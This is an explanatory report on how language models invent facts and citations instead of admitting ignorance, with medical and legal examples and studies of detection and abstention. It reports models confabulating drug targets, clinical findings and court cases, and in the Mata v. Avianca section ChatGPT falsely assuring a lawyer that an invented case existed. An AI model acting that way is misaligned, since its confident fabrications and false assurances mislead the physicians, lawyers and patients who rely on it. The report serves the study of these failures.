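# Telling Language Model Confabulation from Honest Ignorance in Medicine and Law

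## Confabulation, honest ignorance and what the user has to tell apart

Large language models are programs that write text piece by piece, predicting at each step what is likely to come next. Physicians, lawyers, patients and litigants use them to answer questions, summarise records and draft documents. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer, it often produces an answer anyway, largely because of how it was trained. That answer may include a symptom the patient never had or a court case that never existed, in sentences that look much like the correct ones around them.

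Sotorasib is a lung cancer drug that targets KRAS G12C, a protein with one particular mutation. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that was asked for the drug's target. Under identical instructions, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is a different mutation. The two answers differ by a single letter, and a reader who needs to ask the question cannot tell from the wording which is right. A reply of "I don't know" would not name the target, but it would send the reader to the drug label.

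### The terms

The answer "G12D" is a confabulation, a specific, plausible statement that a model produces without the knowledge to support it. Such guesses are occasionally true, but the false ones cause harm.

Honest ignorance means not knowing something and showing it. A model can do this by saying "I don't know", by declining to answer because it lacks the knowledge (abstention), or by expressing doubt that matches its real chance of error. A standard disclaimer under every reply does not count, because it is the same whether the reply is solid or a guess.

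A sincere mistake is a false answer that reflects something wrongly learned or wrongly sourced. The training text may have repeated a popular misconception, or the model may have relied on an outdated document in retrieval-augmented generation, where it fetches documents and writes its answer from them. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) call a model that repeats errors in its training data "misinformed" and do not count this as confabulation. "Honest" and "sincere" describe the text and where it came from, and do not imply that the model has a mind.

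Confabulation was originally a clinical term. Patients with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, fill gaps in memory with coherent false stories and typically believe them. Researchers can provoke something similar by having people answer questions they don't know the answer to. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) quotes one such answer, in which a person used proper financial vocabulary to make up a flat 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory payouts at 65 for a kind of American retirement account. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued that "confabulation" suits language models better than "hallucination", since a hallucination is a false perception and models perceive nothing, though they conceded that fewer people understand the word "confabulation".

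"Hallucination" is still the more common term, and it covers any false or unsupported model output. Some definitions are broader still. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) includes any misleading medical content. One of its examples is a summary stating that a patient denied leg swelling, where the original note used the word "edema", which means swelling anywhere in the body. Few physicians would put that in the same class as an invented drug. The US standards agency NIST uses "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), but applies it to confidently stated false content of any origin, including sincere mistakes.

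In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. A published hallucination rate may therefore include replies of "I don't know".

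Even the narrower term, confabulation, has competing tests. Nobody can verify from the outside whether a model had a piece of knowledge, so researchers infer it from repeated questioning. Suppose someone asks a model about sotorasib ten times. If the answers vary and none is right, both research groups would call this confabulation. If the model gives the correct answer, "G12C", four times in ten, Farquhar and colleagues would still call the wrong answers confabulations, because they define a confabulation as an answer that changes with irrelevant details. Kim, Gal and colleagues would call the error a "semantic illusion" instead, because they take one correct answer under any rephrasing or setting as evidence that the knowledge is accessible. If the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, Farquhar and colleagues would suspect a learned error, while Kim, Gal and colleagues would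 classify it as a confabulation. Testing for varied answers therefore misses inventions that are the same every time, while testing whether the model is ever right also counts textbook misconceptions as confabulations.

Kim, Gal and colleagues also tested two small open models on trivia-style questions, with and without an instruction to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. With the instruction, confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the wrongly answered questions, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The scoring somewhat overstates the improvement, because a question the model never got right counted as "uncertain" if the model admitted uncertainty in response to just one version of the prompt. Automatic detectors based on uncertainty missed about half of the remaining confabulations.

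### Three tasks that studies run together

A physician reading a discharge summary, or a judge reading a brief, has only one text and cannot ask the same question ten times and compare the answers. Such a reader might hope to tell whether an answer is invented or correct. Whether a false answer is an invention or a sincere mistake is a separate question, and so is whether a machine wrote the text.

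Users most need to tell invented answers from correct ones, because they act on the answers. An oncologist who gave a patient sotorasib because of the answer "G12D" would be giving the wrong drug, and it would make no difference to the patient whether the model had invented the "D" or learned it from a misprint.

The difference between invention and mistake matters more to whoever has to repair the system. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, sorted the errors of three small models by whether the model reliably gave the right answer under a neutral prompt. They then put an instruction to be factual and precise in front of each question. Depending on the model and set-up, this fixed between 9% and 51% of the errors that the models made despite having the knowledge. Where the knowledge was missing it fixed about 3% at best, and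 there the remedy has to be an outside source or abstention. (Their missing-knowledge group still mixes inventions with things wrongly learned.)

It is often impossible to tell from a single text what caused an error. *Black Box Warning*, an article on infectious-disease consultation, describes a test in which the early OpenAI model GPT-3.5 drew up a plan for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan had the patient start HIV drugs immediately, although a randomised trial had found that this raises mortality in such patients. The article classes the error as confabulation, but the model could equally have learned a general rule about HIV treatment properly and applied it wrongly, and a specialist will reject the plan in either case.

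Recognising machine prose is a different skill from judging whether it is true, and chatbot users already know that a machine wrote the reply. Some people are very good at recognising it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had five frequent users of language models judge 300 articles, and the majority vote was wrong about one. Such people seem to be exceptional, since the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) found that people on average do not reliably beat chance. But even the experts relied heavily on particular words, and the words typical of machine prose appear in its true sentences as well as its false ones. These words are surface cues, which are features of the text itself (tone, detail, format, hedging) that a reader might take as a sign of truth or error, but they indicate only who wrote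 the text.

Many experiments blur the distinction between a text's origin and its truth by having participants sort texts into "real" and "fake". Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) point out in *Can Humans Tell?* that an accurate machine-written paraphrase of a true story fits neither category, and they used separate scales for origin and truth. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) also scored the two separately. Participants who read truthful machine-written texts were right about the truth 65.8% of the time and about the origin 44.6% of the time. For fake machine-written texts, the figures were 75.1% and 58.6%. The study was about disinformation, so the percentages do not carry over to clinical notes or legal briefs, but they show that readers can be better at judging whether a text is true than whether a machine wrote it.

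Recognising AI involvement does not seem to make people warier either. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, gave 99 students one of three AI-written dialogues about exercise and mental health, one accurate and two pseudoscientific. Students who recognised AI involvement gave an average credibility rating of 4.11 out of 7, compared with 4.18 among those who thought two humans were talking. The study had 33 readers per dialogue, so it could have missed a modest effect, and these averages combine ratings of the accurate and pseudoscientific dialogues.

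### Catches, false alarms and trust

Two numbers measure how well a reader spots a model's inventions. The catch rate is the share of false statements the reader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound statements the reader flags. Both are needed, because a reader who flags everything has a perfect catch rate but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 statements are invented, and a reader flags 60% of the invented statements and 20% of the sound ones.

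| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 flags, 30 are right, or about one in seven, and 20 inventions go unflagged. Inventions make up about 2.6% of the unflagged text, down from 5% of the whole, but the reader has 220 statements to check. Overall accuracy would not show any of this, since the reader is right about 790 statements, while someone who flagged nothing would be right about 950.

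How often a flag is correct depends as much on the mix of statements as on the reader's skill. Suppose an experimenter makes half of the 1,000 statements false. The same reader now raises 400 flags, and 300 of them are correct. A study with such a mix will overstate how often a reader's flags would be correct on a ward where inventions are rare.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgements, separates sensitivity (how well someone can tell signal from noise) from the criterion (how much evidence they need before they respond). *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies this distinction to models, which may give false answers because their sensitivity is poor or because they answer too readily. The distinction applies equally to readers. A physician may miss an invented finding because nothing about it looks wrong, or may doubt it but not act on the doubt.

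When users let a confabulation pass, the cause is often automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence or one's own better judgement. This bias makes users less likely to flag any answer, so they catch fewer confabulations but also raise fewer false alarms. NIST warns that such deference can worsen the risks of confabulation, and that some experts err the other way and avoid useful systems.

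Calibration is how closely stated or felt confidence matches how often the answers are right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the example of a weather forecast. If a well-calibrated forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on 30% of such days. Likewise, answers that a model marks as 90% certain should be right 90% of the time. Readers can also be badly calibrated, as when a lawyer feels sure of ten software-generated citations but is right about only six.

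### How to check a citation or a reference

A citation at least gives the reader something to look up. Salisbury University labels the parts of *Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc.*, 60 F.3d 913, 915 (2d Cir. 1994) as an example. The citation gives the names of the parties, then the volume (60), the reporter, or series of printed decisions (F.3d, the third series of the Federal Reporter), the page where the opinion begins (913) and the page the writer relies on (915). The brackets hold the court, here the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, and the year. Some citations add a parallel citation, which points to the same opinion in another reporter, as Gonzaga University School of Law's *Case Citation Elements* shows.

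The checker first looks for an opinion at that volume and page and compares the names. This step alone would have exposed the invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made such fabrications notorious. The checker then reads page 915, which takes longer, because the case may be a misdescribed source, meaning a real case or paper cited for a claim it does not contain.

Free Law Project (2024), which runs the free case-law database CourtListener, launched a service that looks up legal citations automatically. It extracts the citations from up to about fifty pages of text, matches the valid ones to opinions and marks the rest as invalid or ambiguous. The database held nearly ten million citations when the service launched and, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, later grew to about 18.1 million.

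A failed lookup does not prove that a citation was invented. Many American opinions are behind the paywalls of Westlaw and Lexis, and some are not even there, as Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* points out. In Canada, where the free database CanLII holds most court opinions, a failed lookup is stronger evidence of invention. A reviewer for LawNext (2025) tried a commercial checker that relies on CourtListener. It flagged the cases the reviewer had made up, but also several real ones. Some of the real cases had only a Westlaw number, and in others the brief had abbreviated a name. Each of these false alarms requires a manual search.

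A medical reference has its own standard parts. For example, Kim, Gal and colleagues cite a psychiatric paper for the clinical meaning of "confabulation": N. Berlyne, "Confabulation", *British Journal of Psychiatry*, volume 120, issue 554, pages 31–39, 1972. They also give its DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the publisher's page. The reader follows the DOI, or searches for the title in PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature, and compares every part, because an invented reference can carry a real DOI that belongs to another paper. The reader then reads the paper, as with a legal case.

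Much clinical text cites no source that a reader could look up. An AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, may add a symptom that nobody mentioned. A reader can check the note only against a recording, the physician's memory or the patient's account.

### Where the evidence comes from

Theory can explain why models invent answers when they could abstain, but it doesn't cover how readers respond. Text analysis can show that inventions differ from sound statements in wording or detail, but a busy reader may still miss the difference. Experiments on readers measure directly whether people notice it, though they often use errors that researchers planted in AI output and participants who know they are being tested. Results also depend on session length. In the experiment by Loth and colleagues, accuracy declined after about 30 texts and participants increasingly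 defaulted to "fake". Tests of added warning signals, such as confidence scores, are only as informative as the signal is accurate, and a signal that works in one system may fail in another.

Records from hospitals and courts come from real use, but they contain only the errors that somebody caught. Users' own reports have the same limitation. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations and 14% were unsure. One of the unsure participants wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

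## Why models invent answers instead of admitting ignorance

In May 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such answers to two stages of training. The first makes a model guess, and the second, which should correct this, partly rewards guessing.

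### Guessing from clean data

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the text of a very large collection of documents. Some false answers repeat errors in those documents, but Kalai and colleagues show that a model would produce false answers even if the documents contained no errors.

Their proof compares writing true statements with an easier job, sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can be used as a sorter because it assigns every statement a probability, and statements above a set threshold can be counted as true and the rest as false. If this sorter misclassifies a certain share of an even mix of true statements and random false ones, the same model will write false statements at a rate of at least about twice that share. Two corrections lower this bound. The first is the ratio of valid answers to invalid ones, which is tiny for birthdays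 because each person has 364 wrong dates. The second is miscalibration, a measure of how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, which pretraining tends to keep small.

Models can sort correct spellings from misspellings well because spelling follows patterns. No pattern connects a person to a birthday, so a model that never saw the date can't tell it from a wrong one. For such arbitrary facts, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen.

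Much of what physicians and lawyers look up is arbitrary in the same sense. No general rule gives a patient's potassium level on a particular day or the page on which a court opinion begins. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that published references fit the theory less well. Scholars mention their papers repeatedly, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few references should appear only once, yet invented references are a prominent problem. The paper's explanation is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

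The proof covers only models whose probabilities match their training text. A model can avoid the bound by abstaining more often than that text would suggest, so invention is not inevitable. For example, a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though few people would find it useful.

### How scoring rewards a guess

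After pretraining, developers train models further to be helpful and accurate, and they compare versions on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student who answers every question on a multiple-choice exam. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could give partial credit.

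OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows the effect by comparing two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

A penalty for wrong answers can make "I don't know" the better choice. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, which is above zero only when *p* is above 75%.

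| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A model torn evenly between "G12C" and "G12D" as the target of sotorasib is in the first row. With no penalty it gains half a point on average by naming one of them, and with a penalty of 3 it does better to abstain. In general, a penalty of *L* makes answering worthwhile above a confidence of *L*/(1 + *L*), so a penalty of 1 sets the bar at 50% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula yields 3.)

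Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. As a simple safeguard, they had each model answer every question twice, compare its answers, and abstain if they disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who ranked versions by accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question and graded the answers by that rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers they tried.

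The experiment also shows that instructions alone made models abstain more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows which technique a given scoring rule favours, but not whether models trained under such rules would become more candid. The claim that benchmarks encourage models to keep guessing rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. Search tools do not remove the incentive either, because a model that finds nothing still gains by guessing.

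### Measuring the spread of answers

The safeguard relies on guesses, which tend to vary. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues detected confabulations using semantic entropy, which measures this variation. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over different outcomes. In semantic entropy the outcomes are meanings, so answers that differ only in wording count as the same.

The first step is to ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, changing only the random numbers that pick each word. A second language model then compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question. If the question is about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. "G12C" and "G12D" go into separate groups because they name different mutations. The last step is to multiply the share *p* of answers in each group by its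 natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign.

If all ten answers fall into one group, the share is 1, its logarithm is 0 and so is the entropy. If they split four, three and three, the sum is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. An even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30. (This is the simpler version of the method. The full version also weights each answer by the probability that the model assigned to its words.)

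One of the test questions asked what the protein STARD10 does. LLaMA 2, a model from 2023, first said that it regulates a cell-growth pathway, then that it organises the cell's skeleton, then that it blocks an enzyme used in cell division. The reference answer is that it transports lipids. Each of the model's answers reads like a line from a textbook, and a reader can tell that the model was guessing only by comparing them.

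Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 69% for entropy computed on the exact words. Semantic entropy can raise false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the software counted these as different meanings although both were right.

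The method can't detect a model that is consistently wrong. Ten answers of "G12D" give an entropy of 0, as do ten answers of "G12C", because the calculation doesn't use the true answer. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* extends the point from single facts to explanations, where a model may continue a line of reasoning with high statistical confidence and still give an invalid account of the cause. Low entropy therefore gives little assurance to a physician who wants to know why a patient's sodium has fallen, since the model may repeat a stock explanation ten times that doesn't fit the patient.

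### Errors despite knowledge

A model's answers can also vary when it has the right answer stored. Simhi and colleagues, whose work on repairing errors came up in the previous section, distinguish errors caused by missing knowledge from errors made despite having it. To test for knowledge, they asked three small models each trivia question six times, always after three sample questions with correct answers. One attempt used the model's most probable words, and the other five allowed some randomness. They classed the knowledge as missing if the correct answer never appeared and as present if it appeared all six times. They set aside questions with results in between, so the classification covers only the two ends of a spectrum.

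They then asked the questions with known answers again in four altered settings. In the mildest, they told the model to be entirely factual and precise. In another, a persona asked for help with very hard questions. The third used a story about two students, with spelling mistakes and a hint that barely passing would be enough. In the harshest, they put three other questions with wrong answers before the new one. Depending on the model and setting, the model now gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions it had answered correctly six times out of six.

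Even asking for precision caused errors. When asked to be precise, Mistral-7B changed its location for the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific, and Llama-3.1-8B changed Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The altered prompts also contained one sample question instead of the three in the knowledge test, which may account for some of the change. Either way, the errors show that a minor change to the prompt can make a small model get a fact wrong that it had seemed to know well.

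A reader who sees the false statement "The Java Trench is in the Pacific Ocean" cannot tell whether the model never learned the correct answer or knew it and still got it wrong. The other answers the model would give can separate the two cases, and simple classifiers could partly separate them using its internal activity, but the reader sees neither. Readers also cannot learn which questions are risky in general, because the three models went wrong on different ones.

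### How often models admit ignorance

If readers cannot tell from the text that an answer is invented, it matters a lot how often models decline to invent one. Researchers can test this by asking about things that do not exist or are not there to find.

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks during clinical decision support*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), a team centred on the Mount Sinai health system in New York, tested six models on clinical cases containing false information. They wrote 300 short cases, each with one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease, and physicians checked them. The researchers counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the fabricated detail as if it were real. Failure rates ranged from 50% to 82% across the models. A prompt designed to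 reduce hallucination lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%.

Setting the models to their least random mode did not significantly improve the results. That fits the account of entropy above, since removing the randomness makes a model repeat its most probable answer without adding any knowledge. The experiment is demanding because the user has already asserted that the disease or test exists, so the model has to contradict the user as well as recognise a gap in its knowledge. It therefore measures deference together with confabulation. Every case contained a fabrication, so the results do not show how often the same models would doubt a real but rare test.

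*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) offers a broader measure. The researchers wrote 3,000 questions in four equal groups: invented people, places and ideas; events after the model's training ended; real but very obscure facts; and documents, some of them legal or medical, with the requested value blacked out. Their score, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, runs from 0 to 1 and combines three weighted parts: the share of replies that abstain or hedge (0.30), the share that avoid a flat false statement (0.45), and how well stated confidence matches accuracy when the model answers (0.25). The researchers based the weights on their own judgement of what matters and suggest that a hospital or law firm might set others.

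Epistemic honesty scores for 14 models ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini gave flat false statements in reply to about 65% of the questions, compared with 16% for Claude 5 Sonnet. General reading ability did not explain the gap. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 259 questions correctly when given a document containing the answer, yet ranked twelfth for epistemic honesty. The newer model scored higher in all four pairs of older and newer models from the same family, by an average of 0.05, but four pairs are too few to establish a trend.

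Abstaining in one situation did not predict abstaining in another. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on blacked-out documents but tenth on invented entities, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented entities and eleventh on the documents. A hospital choosing software to summarise charts would therefore need different tests from a law firm choosing software to help with case law.

The true rates of false statements are probably lower than those above. Software sorted the replies into categories, and two people who checked a sample of 560 found that it had missed a good deal of hedging and abstention. In that sample, it understated the share of replies that avoided a flat false statement by about 15 percentage points on average. The size of the error differed between model families, but the ranking held up better, with the same four Claude models on top under human labels. The researchers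 also excluded any reply for which a model had used extra reasoning steps, so the results may not carry over to models in their reasoning modes.

The nearest legal counterpart is Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), which builds on CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American court opinions. In each passage, the court cites a case and states its holding (what that case decided). The test blanks out the holding and offers five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five is right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, chosen at random, he also replaced the correct candidate with a similar holding from another case, making the sixth option correct.

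Six generative language models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the 1,670 passages that lacked the correct one. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest error rate at 38%, followed by GPT-6 Luna at 67%, Claude Haiku 5.5 at 81% and GPT-4o-mini, the highest, at 86%. In one passage about equitable remedies, all six chose the same wrong holding. Such an answer would give a lawyer a false description of the source. When the correct holding was present, the six models wrongly chose "none" less than 8% of the time.

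Demir also tested four "decision models", a new kind of system that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in only 30% of the passages that had no right one, but it also abstained in 26% of the passages that had one. As a compromise, Demir tried accepting one system's answer only if a second system agreed. For Gemini, this cut wrong holdings from 18.4% to 9.4% of all passages, but raised the share of passages sent to a person unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a wasted lookup. Demir knows of no measurement of that, and tried several values. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad, the best arrangement for most pairs of systems sends more than half of the passages to a person.

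The models in this test had an easier task than a chatbot usually does, because they only had to select "none of these" from a list. But Demir ran them at low reasoning settings, and most were small, inexpensive versions, so stronger models might do better. However, AbstentionBench, a benchmark that Demir cites, found across twenty datasets that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

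### Whether a model can be honest about ignorance

In *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation", because the words suggest that a model works differently when its output is false. In their view, the same process of predicting words produces both true and false sentences. They prefer the term "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished from lying. A liar cares about the truth and tries to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true. They argue that language models are designed to produce text that resembles human writing, whether or not it is true. If they are right, "honest ignorance" is also a misnomer, because a model produces "I don't know" only as another likely string of words.

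Farquhar and colleagues take the success of semantic entropy as evidence that models have more information about their own ignorance than their answers reveal. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI data showing that the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after further training. If models do have this information, a reply that conveys it rather than hiding it can reasonably be called "honest."

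The blacked-out documents provide evidence that models can admit ignorance in response to a real gap. Şenol and colleagues restored the missing value and asked the same questions again. Over 3,624 pairs, the models abstained or hedged 96.6% of the time when the value was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was there, so they were not just repeating a stock phrase regardless of the facts. The researchers ran no such comparison for the other three kinds of question, where the gap is in what the model has learned and abstention was much less reliable.

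Hicks, Humphries and Slater could accept all this, because their criticism concerns what a system aims at, and a thermometer can be accurate without caring about temperature. But a physician or lawyer needs the model to output "I don't know" when it lacks the answer and only then, whether or not it cares about truth. The phrase "honest ignorance" can describe that behaviour without settling what the model aims at.

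Models' stated confidence gives the sceptics some support. Şenol and colleagues asked models for a confidence figure after every reply and told them to report zero if they had given no answer. Depending on the model, they reported zero for between 7% and 80% of abstentions. Some routinely reported 95% or more when they abstained, perhaps meaning that they were sure they should abstain. In Demir's pilot for the CaseHOLD test, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence averaged 91% on the passages where it wrongly picked a holding. The figure was still somewhat informative, because discarding every answer below 90% cut the wrong picks about as much as a check by a decision model did. But Demir needed passages with known answers to find that cut-off, and a lawyer who saw only "85% confident" would have no reason to think that 85% is low for this model.

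## What fabricated medical and legal text looks like

*Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues* found that speakers say "uh" and "um" when they doubt what they are saying. Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, argued that listeners use such pauses, together with intonation, to judge how much a speaker knows.

Pauses, intonation and words like "um" are imperfect signals of a speaker's uncertainty. People say "um" less when they can see their listener, and some people bluff. One person, for example, made up a 15% withdrawal tax and described it in proper financial vocabulary. Writing removes the pauses and intonation, so the reader has only hedges such as "I think" or "if I remember rightly", which the writer has to choose to include.

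Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, describe another cue, the pattern of a person's errors. People tend to go wrong at the edges of what they know, so someone who makes one mistake in calculus will probably make others, and will answer some calculus questions with "I don't know". Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors are spread over all topics, and that the models are as confident when wrong as when right. If so, ten correct statements in a row are weaker evidence that the eleventh is correct than they would be from a human author.

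The point about confidence fits the evidence on why models guess, but the point about clustering is too strong. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had three older models (GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus) write 189 essay answers, and a law graduate checked every law and precedent mentioned in them. About 67% of the mentions of precedents were false, compared with 15% of the mentions of laws. The rate for laws and precedents combined ranged from 15% in administrative law to 41% in criminal procedure. Errors do cluster, but a reader has to know beforehand where they cluster, because a false precedent looks like a true one.

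The overall quality of an answer did not show how much of it was fabricated either. Law faculty members marked the essays, and o3 and Claude 3 Opus both averaged about 30 out of 100. Yet about 30% of o3's mentions of laws and precedents were false, compared with 11% of Claude's. The o3 answers contained 539 false mentions, but the markers brought up invented sources in those answers only seven times in their written comments. Comments were optional, so the markers may have noticed more.

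### One invented opinion

In 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case as filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that sets a two-year limit. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit. He asked ChatGPT for supporting cases, then for more, and it made them up. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief that cited them after reading it for flow and grammar.

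One of the cases that the plaintiff's lawyers cited in *Mata v. Avianca* was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find it, so the court ordered LoDuca, one of the plaintiff's lawyers, to produce a copy, and he filed text that ChatGPT had written. Judge Castel went through that text in his 2023 ruling.

Much of the fabricated court opinion looked right. It had a case name, a docket number and a panel of three real federal judges, one of them named as the author. It described in detail how an airline had refused to board a passenger on an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York, with a stop in Guangzhou. It also discussed the right treaty and the right section of the bankruptcy code.

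Anyone who read the text slowly could have found some of the flaws. The case begins as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and then becomes Anish Varghese's claim over a missed flight. Quotation marks are often unpaired, and the opinion stops without a conclusion.

Other flaws took legal knowledge to spot. The passenger files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy as a tactical response to losing in the lower court, but later appears, without explanation, to be in Chapter 13, a different procedure. One of the three judges, Patrick Higginbotham, belongs to the Fifth Circuit, not the Eleventh. Even a specialist might have missed this error, because federal judges sometimes sit as visitors on other courts.

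A reader could find the remaining flaws only by searching. The docket number belongs to an unrelated case, *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and the volume and page number lead to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court. The invented opinion also cites other cases, several of which do not exist. Two of its false citations combine a real case name and its real volume number with the wrong reporter. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a Supreme Court decision at 516 U.S. 217, but the invented opinion cites it as 516 F.3d 1237, which might have looked familiar to a lawyer who half remembered the case.

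Six real cases with correct names and citations were the hardest to notice. All six would have passed a database lookup. One of them, *In re Rimstat*, concerns penalties for lawyers' misconduct and does not discuss the bankruptcy rule at issue. Another, *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tsui Yuan Tseng*, is a Supreme Court decision about air travel but does not contain the words the invented opinion quotes from it.

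The contradictions in the story became visible only when the court demanded a longer text. The brief had contained just citations and short excerpts, which included too little of the story to reveal them. Avianca's lawyers exposed the cases as fake by searching for them. Schwartz had also looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but he didn't tell the court. When he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

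Schwartz testified that the cases had seemed authentic because they had captions, judges from the right places and detailed facts. His testimony is weak evidence of how convincing they were, because Castel found that Schwartz had acted in bad faith and rejected part of his account. Castel already had reason to doubt the opinions when he read them, so his findings show what a suspicious judge can notice. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an opinion.

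ChatGPT wrote these opinions in early 2023. Current models seldom lose track of a plaintiff within a page. The flaws a lay reader could have noticed have therefore probably become the rarest, but a wrong page number looks the same whichever model wrote it.

### Kinds of legal error

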